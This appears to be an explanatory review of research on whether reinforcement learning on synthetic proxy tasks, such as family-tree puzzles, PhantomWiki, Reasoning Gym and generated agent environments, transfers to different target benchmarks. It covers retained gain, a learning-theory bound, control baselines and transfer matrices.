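# Whether training on synthetic proxy tasks transfers to a different target evaluation, and what controls the transfer

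## What a proxy training objective is and how transfer is measured

Developers of AI systems often cannot train a model directly on the work they want it to do, because good examples may be scarce or the results may be too expensive to grade. Instead, they train it on proxy tasks, which are substitutes that a program can generate and grade in any quantity, and hope that the improvement carries over. Language models now get much of their later training this way. Sometimes the improvement carries over, sometimes it is limited to the proxy tasks, and in some cases the model gets worse at the work its developers wanted.

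In one experiment in *Learning from Synthetic Data Improves Multi-Hop Reasoning*, Kabra, Yin and colleagues (2026) trained small language models on 10,000 puzzles about invented families. A typical puzzle lists marriages and births. For example, Noah and Barbara have a son, Aiden, and Aiden and Lucy have a child, Atlas. The puzzle also includes several other couples, and the model has to work out that Noah is Atlas's grandfather. The researchers then tested the models on questions about real Wikipedia articles, such as which towns besides Yodobashi merged into the ward that gave a Japanese electronics chain its name. The puzzles contain no facts about Japanese towns, but both kinds of question require the model to find one fact and use it to reach the next.

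The puzzles are synthetic tasks, which a program or a model generates, usually along with an answer that a computer can check. The puzzles and their marking rule form a proxy objective, which developers train a model on in place of what they care about. The article questions and their marking rule form the target evaluation, which the developers use to judge success in the end. Transfer is the change in the target score that training on the proxy causes, and it is negative if the score falls.

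The proxy and the target each consist of a distribution of tasks and a scoring rule, and they can differ in either one. In the family-tree experiment, they differ in both. A puzzle answer earns a point only if it exactly matches the stored answer, while the article questions use F1, a score from 0 to 1 that gives partial credit for shared words. If the reference answer is "Jane Smith" and a model writes "Dr Jane Smith", exact matching gives 0 and F1 gives 0.8.

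*Alignment via Generalization* (Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua, 2026) gives examples in which only the scoring rule or only the data differs from the target. A developer who cares about the number of wrong classifications may train on the right data but use the hinge loss as a stand-in because it is easier for an algorithm to minimise. A cow detector trained only on cows on grass may fail on cows on sand, even though its scoring rule was the intended one. The paper's driving example is harder to classify. A model that learns to imitate human drivers can lower its average error by predicting routine steering more precisely while getting worse at rare hazards, because hazards make up so little of the average. Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure tends to lose its value once people optimise for it, concerns gaps of this sort.

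Measuring transfer requires a trustworthy score on the target task. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) considers research tasks on which human judgement is systematically flawed. Developers could train on tasks that are easier to supervise and rely on the model to generalise, but without a trustworthy target score they would have to predict the transfer rather than measure it.

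### Difficulty, meaning and coverage

Distribution shift is a difference between the situations in a model's training and those in its evaluation. The term is too broad to be much use in deciding which tasks to build, so it helps to split it into three kinds of mismatch.

The most obvious mismatch between proxy and target tasks is difficulty. The proxy tasks may need fewer steps than the target or be so hard that the model never succeeds at them. Mismatch in meaning includes differences in words, facts and tools. A family-tree puzzle consists of short, uniform sentences about invented people, while the article questions come with real prose and paragraphs irrelevant to the answer. Coverage is how much of the target's variety is present in training. The family-tree puzzles contain little besides kinship, so a model trained on them gets no practice at comparing two dates or places.

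Coverage depends on the training tasks as well as the target tasks, so it can change even when the target stays the same. *Rethinking the Suitability of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms Under Practical Transfer Constraints* (2026) holds the test conditions fixed and widens the range of simulated dynamics in training, so tests that start outside the training range end up inside it.

The survey *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (2026) divides the gap between synthetic and real settings differently, into correctness, difficulty, diversity and fidelity. Diversity is close to coverage, and fidelity overlaps with meaning. Correctness is a separate matter because a synthetic setting that contains factual errors or contradictions can reward wrong answers. This is a fault in the scoring rule, and it would do damage even if the tasks resembled the target perfectly.

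### How the training works

Two training methods are common in this field. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) makes the model more likely to reproduce example responses word by word. It requires worked solutions, which a puzzle generator may not supply. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) requires only an answer that a program can check. The model attempts the problem, the program scores its attempts, and training makes the high-scoring attempts more likely.

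In the version that Kabra, Yin and colleagues used, the model makes a group of attempts at each puzzle, sixteen for the smaller models. The algorithm subtracts the group's average reward from each attempt's reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. Training makes attempts above the average more likely and those below it less likely. If all sixteen attempts fail or all succeed, every reward equals the average and the puzzle contributes nothing. Difficulty matters so much in RLVR partly because the useful puzzles are the ones that the model solves only some of the time.

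An environment is the task generator or simulated setting, together with the rule that scores what the model does in it. For the family-tree puzzles, the environment is a short program. For a model that searches documents over many turns, it also includes the documents and the search tool's results. The harness is the software around the model that supplies its prompts and tools and sets the format for its actions. For example, it may require search queries between one pair of tags and final answers between another. A model capable of finding an answer can still score zero if the harness cannot read its reply.

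Scores also depend on how many attempts the evaluator allows. Pass@k is the probability that at least one of *k* sampled attempts is correct. If a model solves a problem on 10% of independent attempts, its pass@1 is 10% and its pass@50 is 1 − 0.9⁵⁰, or about 99.5%. If training raises the single-attempt rate to 50%, pass@1 increases fivefold but pass@50 barely changes, because the model could already solve the problem within 50 attempts almost every time. A rise in pass@1 alone does not show whether training added a new ability or made an existing one more reliable.

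### Retained gain

A rise on the target means little without a sense of how large a rise was available. Retained gain supplies one. It divides the target gain from proxy training by the target gain from training on data that resemble the target:

$$\text{retained gain} = \frac{\text{score after proxy training} - \text{base score}}{\text{score after target training} - \text{base score}}$$

In an invented example, a model scores 20 on the target before any extra training, 32 after training on the proxy, and 40 after training on target-like data. Proxy training raised the score by 12 points and target-like data raised it by 20, so proxy training retained 12/20, or 60%, of the gain. This percentage is negative if proxy training lowers the score and exceeds 100% if the proxy works better than the target-like data.

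The ratio is unreliable when its denominator, the gain from target training, is small. Scores on a 500-question benchmark, the size that Kabra, Yin and colleagues used, commonly have a standard error of about two points. If the three scores in the example each had an independent error of that size, the 60% would be uncertain by about 12 percentage points in either direction. If target training had raised the score by only 4 points and proxy training by 2.4, the ratio would still be 60%, but the uncertainty would be about 60 percentage points, so retained gain is worth reporting only alongside the raw scores.

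The Transferability Index, a related measure, shows the same weakness in real data. *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (Huan, Li and colleagues, 2025) defines it for models trained on mathematics as the average relative gain on other benchmarks divided by the average relative gain on mathematics, times 100. Computing the index requires no training on target data, but without that training it cannot show how much of the available improvement the model achieved. One SFT model scored +741.5 on a group of four other reasoning benchmarks, even though it got worse on two of them. Nearly all of that figure comes from a single planning benchmark, where the score rose from 10.7 for the base model to 69.3 after training, and the small gain in mathematics inflated the ratio further. A second SFT model with similar scores on the four benchmarks, but a much larger gain in mathematics,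 got an index about a tenth as large. The second model's raw scores also show negative transfer, with a fall from 69.2 to 42.3 on IFEval, a test of following instructions.

### A bound from learning theory

It would be convenient to calculate transfer in advance. The best-known attempt is a theorem by Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*. It concerns yes-or-no classification with a source domain, which here plays the part of the proxy, and a target domain. A hypothesis *h* is one particular rule for assigning labels, and the class 𝓗 contains all the rules that the learner could end up with. Leaving out a term for sampling error, the theorem states that for every *h* in the class

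$$\varepsilon_T(h) \;\le\; \varepsilon_S(h) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,d_{\mathcal{H}\Delta\mathcal{H}}(D_S, D_T) + \lambda$$

The left side is the error on the target, and ε_S(*h*) is the error on the source. The middle term, half the divergence, compares how often two rules in the class disagree on source inputs with how often they disagree on target inputs, and is the largest gap between those rates over all pairs of rules. The last term, λ, is the lowest sum of source and target errors that any single rule in the class achieves. If λ is large, no one rule does well on both domains, and training on the source alone cannot be expected to produce a good classifier for the target. With a source error of 5%, a half-divergence of 20% and a λ of 4%, the target error is at most 29%.

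To prove the bound, let *h*\* be the best joint rule. The target error of *h* is at most the target error of *h*\* plus the rate at which the two rules disagree on the target. That rate is at most their disagreement rate on the source plus half the divergence. Their disagreement rate on the source is at most the sum of their source errors. Combining these inequalities gives the bound, where λ is the sum of the source and target errors of *h*\*.

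The terms correspond loosely to the kinds of mismatch. Gaps in coverage and difficulty change which inputs occur, so they affect the divergence. A conflict in meaning, where the same input has different correct answers in the two settings, affects λ.

For large models the bound is usually too loose to predict anything. A large network can easily learn to tell a family-tree puzzle from a question about a Wikipedia article, so its class of rules includes one that always answers "no" and another that answers "yes" only to article questions. These two rules never disagree on the source and always disagree on the target. The half-divergence is therefore 100%, and the theorem only limits the target error to some number above 100%. Synthetic data are often this easy to tell from target data, even when they work well.

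The bound is also hard to calculate. Breitholtz and Johansson (2023), in *Practicality of generalization guarantees for unsupervised domain adaptation with neural networks*, point out that nobody can estimate λ without labelled target data, and that finding the largest gap over all pairs of rules is intractable for neural networks. They chose four bounds that are easier to compute and calculated them for two modest tasks, recognising digits and classifying X-rays. All four came out above one, which is uninformative because an error rate can't exceed one. Some became tight when the researchers used part of the training data to set a better starting point for the calculation, so the approach may still be useful for small image classifiers.

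The ceiling is also limited because it depends on *h* only through its source error, which tighter arithmetic would not change. Two models with equal puzzle scores therefore get the same ceiling, regardless of what they knew beforehand or whether they learned by SFT or RLVR.

The theorem still helps organise the problem, and *Triage Before Fine-Tuning* (2026), on adapting models that control robots, explicitly uses it as a "structural analogy". A companion result is useful in the same way. If a learner gives weight α to target data and 1 − α to source data, the gap between its weighted error and its true target error is at most (1 − α) times the sum of the half-divergence and λ. Giving target data more weight therefore lowers this limit, even though the distance between the two domains stays the same.

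### Comparisons that a claim of transfer needs

Since theory does not settle the matter, a claim of transfer rests on experiments, and these need four points of comparison.

- The untrained model, in the same harness. Kabra, Saravana Selvam and colleagues (2026), in *PhantomEnvironments*, tested their search models with a stronger document retriever than the one they had used in training, and found that it raised scores for trained and untrained models alike. Had they set the trained models' new scores against base scores from the weaker retriever, they would have counted the better retriever as transfer.

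- A control for answer formatting. Here researchers reward a model merely for putting its answer where the marking program looks for it, whether or not the answer is right. When Kabra, Yin and colleagues did this, one model's F1 on HotpotQA, a set of questions about Wikipedia articles, rose from 0.02 to 0.43, while the other three models moved by 0.05 or less. For that one model, a large improvement over the base score would have been weak evidence of better reasoning.

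- Equal compute spent on ordinary data. Extra training of almost any kind can change a score. *Fara-1.5* (2026), on models that operate a web browser, describes a test of synthetic copies of four websites. The control model trained on a small amount of data from other sites, and the comparison model trained additionally on the copies. The control helps to show whether the copies add something, but on that design part of any difference could come from the larger amount of training. The same care applies to pre-pretraining, a phase of training on synthetic data before the main training on natural text, where the fair alternative is to spend the same compute on more text.

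- Training on target-like data, with the same number of examples and the same method. This gives the denominator of retained gain, and the choice of data affects the answer. In the family-tree study's own comparison, models did best on each of three article benchmarks after training on that benchmark's own training set. A researcher who takes the target-like data from a neighbouring benchmark will therefore tend to get a smaller denominator, and the proxy will appear to retain more than it does.

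## The view that synthetic tasks teach general skills

Real questions usually require several abilities at once. To work out which towns merged into a Japanese ward, a model has to read encyclopedia prose, ignore irrelevant paragraphs and use one fact to find the next. It may instead recall the answer from its training data. Training on such questions reinforces whichever of these the model relied on, so developers can't be sure what they are strengthening.

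Researchers who favour synthetic tasks argue that a generator can remove most of this. A model can't rely on memory when the people in a puzzle are invented, and sentences that follow a template are easy to read. The main difficulty left is linking the facts, and a model earns more reward only by getting better at that. Its performance should then improve on any target that depends on the same ability, even one that looks nothing like the puzzles. The approach is also cheap, because an ordinary computer can run the generator and nobody has to label anything. Developers can also set the number of steps in each puzzle.

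Kabra and colleagues apply this argument to knowledge composition, which they define as integrating information across several steps. They consider it a fundamental skill that a model can learn in an invented world and then use in the real one.

### Four sets of puzzles and five benchmarks

The family-tree puzzles, which ask how two people are related, were one of four datasets in their study, each with 10,000 training examples. PhantomWiki reverses the task by giving the relationship and asking for the person. Each prompt contains short articles about all 25 people in an invented world, and a question might ask for the nephew of a friend of the person whose hobby is birdwatching. The model has to move between articles to find the birdwatcher, then the birdwatcher's friends, then their nephews.

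The other two datasets are further from question answering. GSM-∞ contains generated school arithmetic word problems with 2 to 20 operations each. Each knights-and-knaves puzzle gives statements by two to six people, and the model works out who is telling the truth.

All four models were small, with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. Three came from Alibaba's Qwen family and the fourth was Microsoft's Phi-4-mini-reasoning. The researchers trained them with RLVR and then tested them on 500 questions from each of five benchmarks. Questions in HotpotQA and 2WikiMultihopQA take two steps to answer, those in MuSiQue take two to four, and those in SynthWorlds-RM take two to six. CofCA's creators took questions from HotpotQA, 2WikiMultihopQA and MuSiQue and rewrote them by hand so that remembered facts would not help.

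Training on the puzzles raised scores on all five benchmarks, and the smallest models gained the most. After training on PhantomWiki, Qwen3-0.6B improved its F1 by between 56% and 131%, depending on the benchmark. These percentages are relative to low starting scores, such as 0.36 on HotpotQA and 0.14 on MuSiQue. Better recall of Wikipedia can't easily explain the improvement on CofCA.

Three of the four models kept improving as they trained on more puzzles, but Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct levelled off quickly. It was also the one that improved a lot when the researchers rewarded only answer formatting, so part of its gain was probably a habit that takes few examples to learn.

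Results were less consistent for two larger models, Qwen3-4B and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which already did well before training. Kabra and colleagues suggest that memory limits may have contributed, because they had to cut the number of attempts per puzzle from sixteen to eight for Qwen3-4B and to four for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. But Phi-4-mini-reasoning trained with the same reduced settings as Qwen3-4B and still improved, so the settings are unlikely to be the whole explanation. This leaves a gap in the evidence, since companies usually deploy much larger models than these.

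### The same puzzles with supervised fine-tuning

GSM-∞ supplies worked solutions as well as answers, so the researchers could compare SFT with RLVR on the same problems. They trained two models each way and measured accuracy on new GSM-∞ problems and F1 on HotpotQA.

| Model | Test | Untrained | After SFT | After RLVR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | GSM-∞ | 2% | 77% | 65% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | HotpotQA | 0.36 | 0.40 | 0.48 |
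| Qwen3-1.7B | GSM-∞ | 14% | 77% | 85% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | HotpotQA | 0.59 | 0.58 | 0.67 |

For the smaller model, SFT worked better than RLVR on the puzzles but worse on the target, so a developer who chose by puzzle score would have picked the worse method for the target.

Kabra and colleagues conclude that SFT can overfit to the synthetic task and fail to teach composition. The smaller model did gain 0.04 on HotpotQA after SFT, but the scores before and after each have a standard error of about 0.02, so the gain may be noise. The test also covers only one dataset and one target, and the models were copying solutions that came with the generator. SFT on more varied worked solutions might transfer better.

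### Whether closeness to the target mattered

If composing facts is one general skill, the choice among puzzles that require it should not matter much. The four datasets allow a rough test of this because PhantomWiki resembles the target more than the arithmetic problems do.

Arithmetic training raised Qwen3-0.6B's F1 on HotpotQA from 0.36 to 0.48, a relative gain of 34%. Training on PhantomWiki raised the model's F1 by at least 56% on every benchmark, which implies a HotpotQA score of 0.56 or higher. The arithmetic result is probably the best single piece of evidence for a general skill, because arithmetic problems look so little like reading questions. PhantomWiki's larger gain suggests that much of the benefit still depended on how closely the training task resembled the benchmark.

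The comparison can't show which similarity to the benchmarks mattered. PhantomWiki questions, like the benchmarks, require the model to search through mostly irrelevant articles. They can also have several correct answers, so the researchers rewarded answers by F1 instead of exact match, and they later used F1 on the target too.

Training on real questions, with the same method and number of examples, worked even better, so PhantomWiki's retained gain was below 100%. Kabra and colleagues expected this because templated puzzles lack the linguistic complexity of real text. They recommend synthetic data mainly because real questions are scarce and expensive.

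### Whether the skill was already there

The researchers looked for more direct signs that the models had learned to compose facts. They tested models trained on PhantomWiki and GSM-∞ on new problems from the same generators and sorted the results by the number of articles or arithmetic operations involved. Performance rose at every length, including lengths beyond those in training. On MuSiQue and CofCA, which come with correct answers to the intermediate steps, they checked how often those answers appeared in the models' written reasoning. For the Japanese ward question, they would check whether the model names the ward before it lists the towns. The intermediate answers appeared more often as training went on, although the reward depended only on the final answer. A model that just wrote down more names would also do better on this measure, but it is still useful evidence because it comes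 from real questions.

The puzzles may not have taught the models to combine facts. Invented facts rule out recalled answers, but they do not show that the models lacked this skill before training. Qwen3-1.7B scored 0.59 on HotpotQA and 0.64 on 2WikiMultihopQA without any puzzle training. Some of those answers may have come from memory or shortcuts, but it would be hard to score that well without sometimes combining facts. The developers of Qwen3 and Phi-4-mini-reasoning had already trained them on large amounts of synthetic reasoning data.

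The results by length also leave open whether the model learned a new skill or became more reliable at an old one. Suppose a model gets each step of a problem right 70% of the time, independently of the others. It will solve 49% of two-step problems and 12% of six-step problems. If training raises its accuracy on each step to 90%, it will solve 81% of the two-step problems and 53% of the six-step ones. Scores improve at every length, including lengths the model never practised, even though the model has only become more reliable at steps it could already do. Other researchers have argued that RL mostly makes existing skills more reliable.

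The distinction affects what to expect from the next model, though a developer who only wants better answers may not care about it. If the puzzles mainly make an existing skill more reliable, they will do little for a model that lacks the skill or already uses it consistently. That could explain the weaker results for the two larger models, but two models are too few to test it.

### Transfer between families of puzzles

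The family-tree and knights-and-knaves puzzles came from *Reasoning Gym*, a public library of more than 100 generators. Its developers, Stojanovski, Stanley and colleagues (2025), asked whether practice on one family of puzzles helps with another. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on one category at a time and tested it on categories it had not practised. The table gives accuracy in percent, with dashes where they report no result.

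| Tested on | Untrained | Trained on algebra | Trained on algorithms | Trained on logic | Trained on games |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algebra | 23.8 | – | 52.9 | – | 45.6 |
| Algorithms | 13.5 | 20.7 | – | 16.4 | – |
| Arithmetic | 29.6 | 46.1 | 45.2 | – | – |
| Geometry | 0.8 | – | 23.2 | – | 6.8 |
| Cognition (patterns) | 11.6 | – | – | 24.9 | 24.7 |
| Graphs | 19.8 | – | – | 28.9 | 22.5 |
| Games | 8.4 | 9.2 | – | 7.6 | – |
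| ARC (grid puzzles as text) | 6.5 | 4.2 | – | – | 4.3 |

Accuracy rose in 13 of the 16 pairs, in some cases by more than 20 points. The three drops were small and came on games and ARC, where the untrained model already failed more than 90% of the time.

Stojanovski and colleagues take the results as strong evidence that the training develops transferable reasoning. The games column gives some reason for caution. The model's reward on the games levelled off early in training, and in a separate test, training on some games raised accuracy on a held-out game from zero to only 3.3%. Yet the games-trained model nearly doubled its algebra score. The researchers suggest that games teach the model to satisfy constraints, which algebra also requires. Another possibility is that it learned something useful on any puzzle in the library, such as how to format its answer so the checker can read it.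 Training included a small reward for formatting, and the researchers attribute part of the early rise in reward to it. The table has no control for answer formatting, so it can't show how much formatting contributed to the algebra gain.

Results on established mathematics benchmarks were mixed. The researchers trained two 3-billion-parameter models on algebra, arithmetic and geometry puzzles. On MATH, a collection of competition problems, the Qwen model improved from 48.5 to 58.2. Meta's Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, which trained for 800 steps to Qwen's 600, went from 45.1 to 46.2, with a standard error of about 0.7 on each score. If the puzzles teach a general skill, Qwen learned much more of it than Llama did. Both models gained half a point on GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, which is well within the noise.

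### Synthetic tasks for agents

Developers have also started to generate training tasks for agents, which have to use tools over many turns. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) describes an automated pipeline that produced 1,827 environments. A model collects data from the internet into a database and writes tools for querying it. It then invents a simple task, a solution and a program that checks the solution, and makes the task harder in stages. One task is to plan a three-day trip from Hangzhou with no repeated restaurants and a food budget that depends on the price of the hotel. A plan that meets every condition is hard to find but easy to check. DeepSeek-AI kept only tasks that its model solved at least once in 100 attempts.

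To test whether training on these tasks improves performance on others, the company took a version of DeepSeek-V3.2 that had been through SFT and gave it RL on the synthetic agent tasks alone. Its scores improved substantially on three benchmarks of tool use: τ²-bench, which simulates customer-service conversations, and MCP-Mark and MCP-Universe, in which models operate various kinds of software. An earlier model, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, had received RL only in search and coding environments, which the company found did not improve scores on the same benchmarks.

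The search and coding environments used real tools, such as live web search, while the synthetic ones used tools that a model had written. Real tools were evidently not enough to produce transfer here. But the result also poses a problem for the strongest version of the general-skill view. Searching and coding require a model to plan, call tools and respond to the results, so practicing them should have helped if those skills were fully general. The synthetic tasks may have done better because they look more like the benchmarks, with a request, a database and a set of functions. The two models were also trained separately, so differences other than the choice of tasks could have contributed.

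*SPADE* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) gives more detail on how gains vary with resemblance. A single model writes training environments as Python programs and learns to solve them. It also writes a hint for each environment, then attempts the task with and without the hint. Part of the reward for writing an environment is how much the hint improves the model's success, which is large when the task is possible but not yet mastered. The rest of the reward is highest when the model succeeds about half the time.

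Liu and colleagues trained three Qwen models on tool-use environments that the models had written themselves. The largest, with 30 billion parameters, gained 13.9 points on ACEBench-Agent, 5.7 on the multi-turn part of BFCL, and 3.6 on τ²-bench. They observe that the gains were larger on benchmarks whose structure more closely matches that of the generated environments. ACEBench-Agent shares the environments' typical pattern, in which the model makes several tool calls to change a database and reach a goal.

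The pattern is plausible, but the evidence for it is thin because it comes from only three benchmarks and the researchers judged the match by description instead of measuring it. The order also differed for the 4-billion-parameter model, which gained more on BFCL (10.3 points) than on ACEBench-Agent (8.9), although all three model sizes gained least on τ²-bench. The training data included no benchmark tasks, but the researchers' instructions for writing environments targeted the same family of tasks, so some resemblance was deliberate.

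A second experiment, in which the model wrote games instead of tool-use tasks, tested transfer over a wider range of distances from the training tasks. The 30-billion-parameter model's average over eight benchmarks rose from 50.2 to 58.3, but most of the gain was on other puzzles. The average gain was 13.2 points on four puzzle categories from Reasoning Gym and 2.9 points on the other four benchmarks, which test competition mathematics, university-level science and coding. Among those four, science improved by 5.4 points, coding by 4.1, and the two mathematics tests by about one point each. Liu and colleagues selected the best checkpoint by its average on these same eight benchmarks, which tends to make the gains look slightly larger than they are.

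Training on generated games does not always help either. In one variant, the model kept writing games but was not trained as a designer and had no record of its earlier environments. Its average score fell to 40.5, almost ten points below its score before any training. These games also had rules and automatic scoring, so an argument that synthetic tasks teach general skills has to be about well-chosen tasks.

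### A simulated workplace

Mehta, Ritchie and colleagues (2026) use a more expensive method in *EnterpriseBench CORECRAFT*. They work for Surge AI, a company that sells training data and environments to AI developers, and Corecraft is one of its environments. It simulates the customer-support desk of a fictional computer-parts shop, with more than 2,500 records, such as customers, orders and products, and 23 tools for working with them. Human experts wrote the tasks and a list of criteria for each, so the tasks are not synthetic in the way PhantomWiki's are, though they are still a proxy for other work. A language model judges each response against the criteria, and the reward is the share met.

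The researchers trained GLM 4.6, a model with 357 billion parameters, on a single pass through 1,000 tasks. Its pass rate on 150 held-out Corecraft tasks rose from 25.4% to 36.8%, and it improved on every outside benchmark they report. Its score rose from 68.7% to 76.1% on the retail part of τ²-bench, another simulated shop, and from 91.0% to 95.5% on a test of making several function calls at once. The most interesting result is the rise from 18.8% to 25.6% on Toolathlon, because its 108 long tasks, such as managing servers and grading coursework, have little to do with selling computer parts. The model is also far larger than the ones in the question-answering study, so transfer of this kind is not limited to small models.

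Mehta and colleagues ran the model on Toolathlon three times before training and three times after. The share of tasks it solved at least once rose from 29.6% to 35.2%, while the share it solved all three times nearly doubled, from 9.3% to 17.6%. Much of the improvement was therefore in reliability, as one would expect if training had strengthened abilities the model already had. Three attempts per task are too few to tell whether it also gained new ones.

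The researchers believe that the transfer came from Corecraft's realistic workflows, varied tasks and expert-written criteria. Their experiment can't confirm this because they trained on only one version of the shop. They list a comparison with simplified and synthetic versions as future work. That comparison matters all the more because a company that sells realistic environments benefits if customers believe realism is worth paying for. Training on PhantomWiki transferred to real questions even though its sentences are templated and it has almost no realism, but answering questions from a handful of articles is also much easier to imitate than Corecraft's workflows.

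## The view that gains stay close to the training tasks

A model can also earn more reward on a task by learning something useful only for that task. *Stratagem* (2026), on training language models through games, gives an example from poker. A player can list the possible cases, work out the expected payoff of each and choose the best, a method that also suits many other decisions. Or the player can learn that a king usually wins and bet whenever one turns up. Both habits raise the reward, and nothing in the reward favours the more general one.

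Some researchers expect training to teach mostly strategies that fit the training tasks. On this view, a gain transfers only if the same strategies suit the target evaluation, so positive transfer is uneven and hard to predict. *Exploring Multi-Player Social Games as Verifiable Training Grounds for Large Language Models* (2026) cites one such result from Sarangi and Salam, who used RLVR to train small models on theory-of-mind tasks, which involve working out what other people know or believe. The models improved on similar tasks but not on tasks with a different structure.

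### How to read a transfer matrix

Transfer between a single training domain and test domain may be unusually strong or weak, so researchers often test many pairs in a transfer matrix. They train each copy of a model on a different domain, then test every copy on all the domains. Each row of the matrix is a training domain, each column is a test domain, and each entry is the change in test score.

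The diagonal entries are the gains on the domains that the models practised, and the other entries are the gains on domains they did not practise. The entries in each column would be about equal if training taught only general skills, while the off-diagonal entries would be close to zero if it taught only strategies specific to the practised domain.

Real matrices are rarely symmetrical. Some targets are easier to improve than others, whatever the training, so logic training may help with maths more than maths training helps with logic even if maths doesn't depend on logic. Dividing each entry by the diagonal entry in its column adjusts for this and gives the retained gain.

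### Maths, science, logic and puzzles

In *When Domains Interact*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) built a four-domain matrix by training Qwen3-4B-Base with RLVR on 5,000 problems from one domain at a time. The logic domain contained only knights-and-knaves puzzles, and the puzzle domain covered 36 types of generated puzzle. The table gives the change in accuracy in percentage points.

| Trained on | Maths | Science | Logic | Puzzles |
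|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths | +25.7 | +9.0 | +9.0 | +3.8 |
| Science | +20.8 | +27.3 | +3.6 | +2.3 |
| Logic | +24.2 | +13.4 | +76.6 | +3.4 |
| Puzzles | +18.2 | +18.5 | +12.8 | +26.7 |

The logic results fit the view that gains stay close to the training tasks well. Training on logic raised accuracy on the logic test from 21.1% to 97.7%. Puzzle training brought a moderate gain, to 32.9%, while the models trained on maths and science levelled off at 30.3% and 25.9%. Puzzle training retained 17% of the available gain, maths 12% and science 5%. Similarly, on the puzzle test, no other domain retained more than about 14%.

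Maths scores, by contrast, rose by at least 18 points regardless of the training task, and logic training retained 94% of the gain. Yang, Wang and colleagues suspect that the model had already seen a lot of maths in pretraining. *Where and What to Reward?* (2026) similarly reports that RL on ordinary chat prompts, with a second model rating the responses, improved maths nearly as much as RLVR on maths problems did. A higher maths score is therefore weak evidence that a particular training task taught a general skill.

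In Yang, Liu and colleagues' *Transferability for General Reasoning* (2026), a study of small models across six domains, training on maths raised scores on simulation tasks by 5.0 points, compared with 14.6 for training on tables. *How and Why LLMs Generalize* (2025) found that RL on maths alone damaged other skills less than SFT on maths did, but gains outside maths were still limited.

The science test was GPQA, which has graduate-level questions with four options each, so random guessing should score 25%. The untrained model scored only about 10%, presumably because it often failed to give an answer that the marking program could read. It reached 19.6% after maths training and 21.5% after logic training. Both scores are still below guessing, so the gains may come from better formatting and have little to do with science.

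### The order of training

Yang, Wang and colleagues also trained models on several domains in sequence. They report a separate set of scores for these runs, in which logic training alone reaches 88.1%, so the scores are comparable only with each other. A model trained on maths and then science scored 83.3% on maths and 40.8% on science. A model trained in the reverse order scored 77.8% on maths and 25.4% on science.

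The researchers then tried all six orders of maths, science and logic, and all six of maths, science and puzzles. Final science scores were between 35.9% and 39.4% when maths came before science, and between 26.3% and 32.4% when it came after. The researchers report only one score for each order, but the two ranges don't overlap across the twelve runs, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance.

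Forgetting could explain why science scores fall when maths is trained later, though later training on logic or puzzles lowered them by less than one point. It can't explain why maths scores were also lower when maths followed science, since maths was then the more recent subject. The researchers offer no detailed mechanism. A developer would not have predicted either result from the four-by-four matrix, because training on maths or science alone raised the score on the other.

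### A default strategy in the wrong task

In *Gym-V*, a library of 179 generated environments that show each task to the model as an image, Meng, Du and colleagues (2026) propose an explanation for negative transfer. They trained a model on one of six categories at a time, held out two environments from each category, and tested the model on the held-out environments from all six. Even when the training and test categories match, the results therefore measure performance on environments the model was not trained on.

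Most of the matrix resembles Reasoning Gym's broader transfer, with gains in 25 of the 30 off-diagonal entries. Geometry training was the main exception, lowering the score on algorithmic tasks from 3.6 to 2.5 and on puzzles from 7.5 to 4.1.

Meng and colleagues suggest that training can teach a default strategy that works in one domain and fails in another. Many of the geometry tasks ask for a single quantity, such as an area, which a model may be able to estimate directly from the picture. Many algorithmic tasks require simulating a process step by step, so a direct estimate fails.

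They explain a result from a second matrix, which covers four games, in the same way. Training on FrozenLake, a game about crossing a grid safely, raised the score on that game from 0.3 to 97.7 but lowered the score on 2048 from 0.2 to −2.5. Every move in 2048 slides all the tiles on the board, so cautious habits suited to taking one small step at a time may hurt performance. The other 11 off-diagonal entries were positive, including a 45-point gain on FrozenLake from training on Minesweeper.

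The explanation is plausible, but the researchers offer it as a conjecture, and they do not discuss the drop in puzzle performance after training on geometry, which was the largest in either matrix. *When RL Suppresses Its Own Vocabulary* (2026) has more direct evidence because it tracks the types of steps in a model's written reasoning. Training a 7-billion-parameter model only on puzzles raised the share of hard maths problems it could solve within many attempts, so the training did transfer. But ordinary RL also made the model less likely to abandon a failing approach. A reward for novelty preserved some of the model's habit of changing course and improved transfer. The study covers one model and one family of RL algorithms, and it does not prove that losing this habit caused individual failures.

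Meng and colleagues take an asymmetry in Gym-V's results as a sign that some skills are prerequisites for others, but the asymmetry almost disappears when each gain is measured as a share of the gain from training on the target domain itself. Logic training raised scores on cognition tasks, such as completing visual patterns, by 11.0 points, which is 66% of the 16.7 points gained from cognition training. Cognition training raised logic scores by 5.8 points, or 64% of the 9.0 gained from logic training. In the four-domain study, an asymmetry between logic and maths remains on this measure. Logic training achieved 94% of the maths gain from maths training, while maths training achieved 12% of the logic gain from logic training.

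The researchers also rank training categories by transfer breadth, the sum of the positive entries in a category's row. Cognition comes first with 33.1, which they attribute to the variety of its tasks, and geometry comes last with 17.1. About half of cognition's total is its gain on its own category. Excluding each category's gain on itself, cognition drops to fifth of six, although this slightly disadvantages cognition because it removes the easiest target from its total. Geometry comes last either way, so the claim that narrow training transfers poorly has better support than the claim that variety made cognition the best source.

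### Puzzles made from the same photographs

If gains spread at all, they should spread between puzzles that use the same pictures. *PuzzleCraft* (Jeddi, Karaimer and colleagues, 2025) makes three kinds of puzzle from ordinary photographs. The model has to put shuffled tiles in order, choose the patch that fills a hole, or work out the angle of a rotated photo. The table shows the scores of a Qwen vision-language model after training on each puzzle and on a mixture.

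| Trained on | Jigsaw | Missing patch | Rotation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing further | 25.6 | 21.2 | 53.3 |
| Jigsaw | 36.7 | 21.7 | 33.9 |
| Missing patch | 17.9 | 62.6 | 51.8 |
| Rotation | 25.6 | 20.9 | 70.8 |
| All three | 36.8 | 48.6 | 83.2 |

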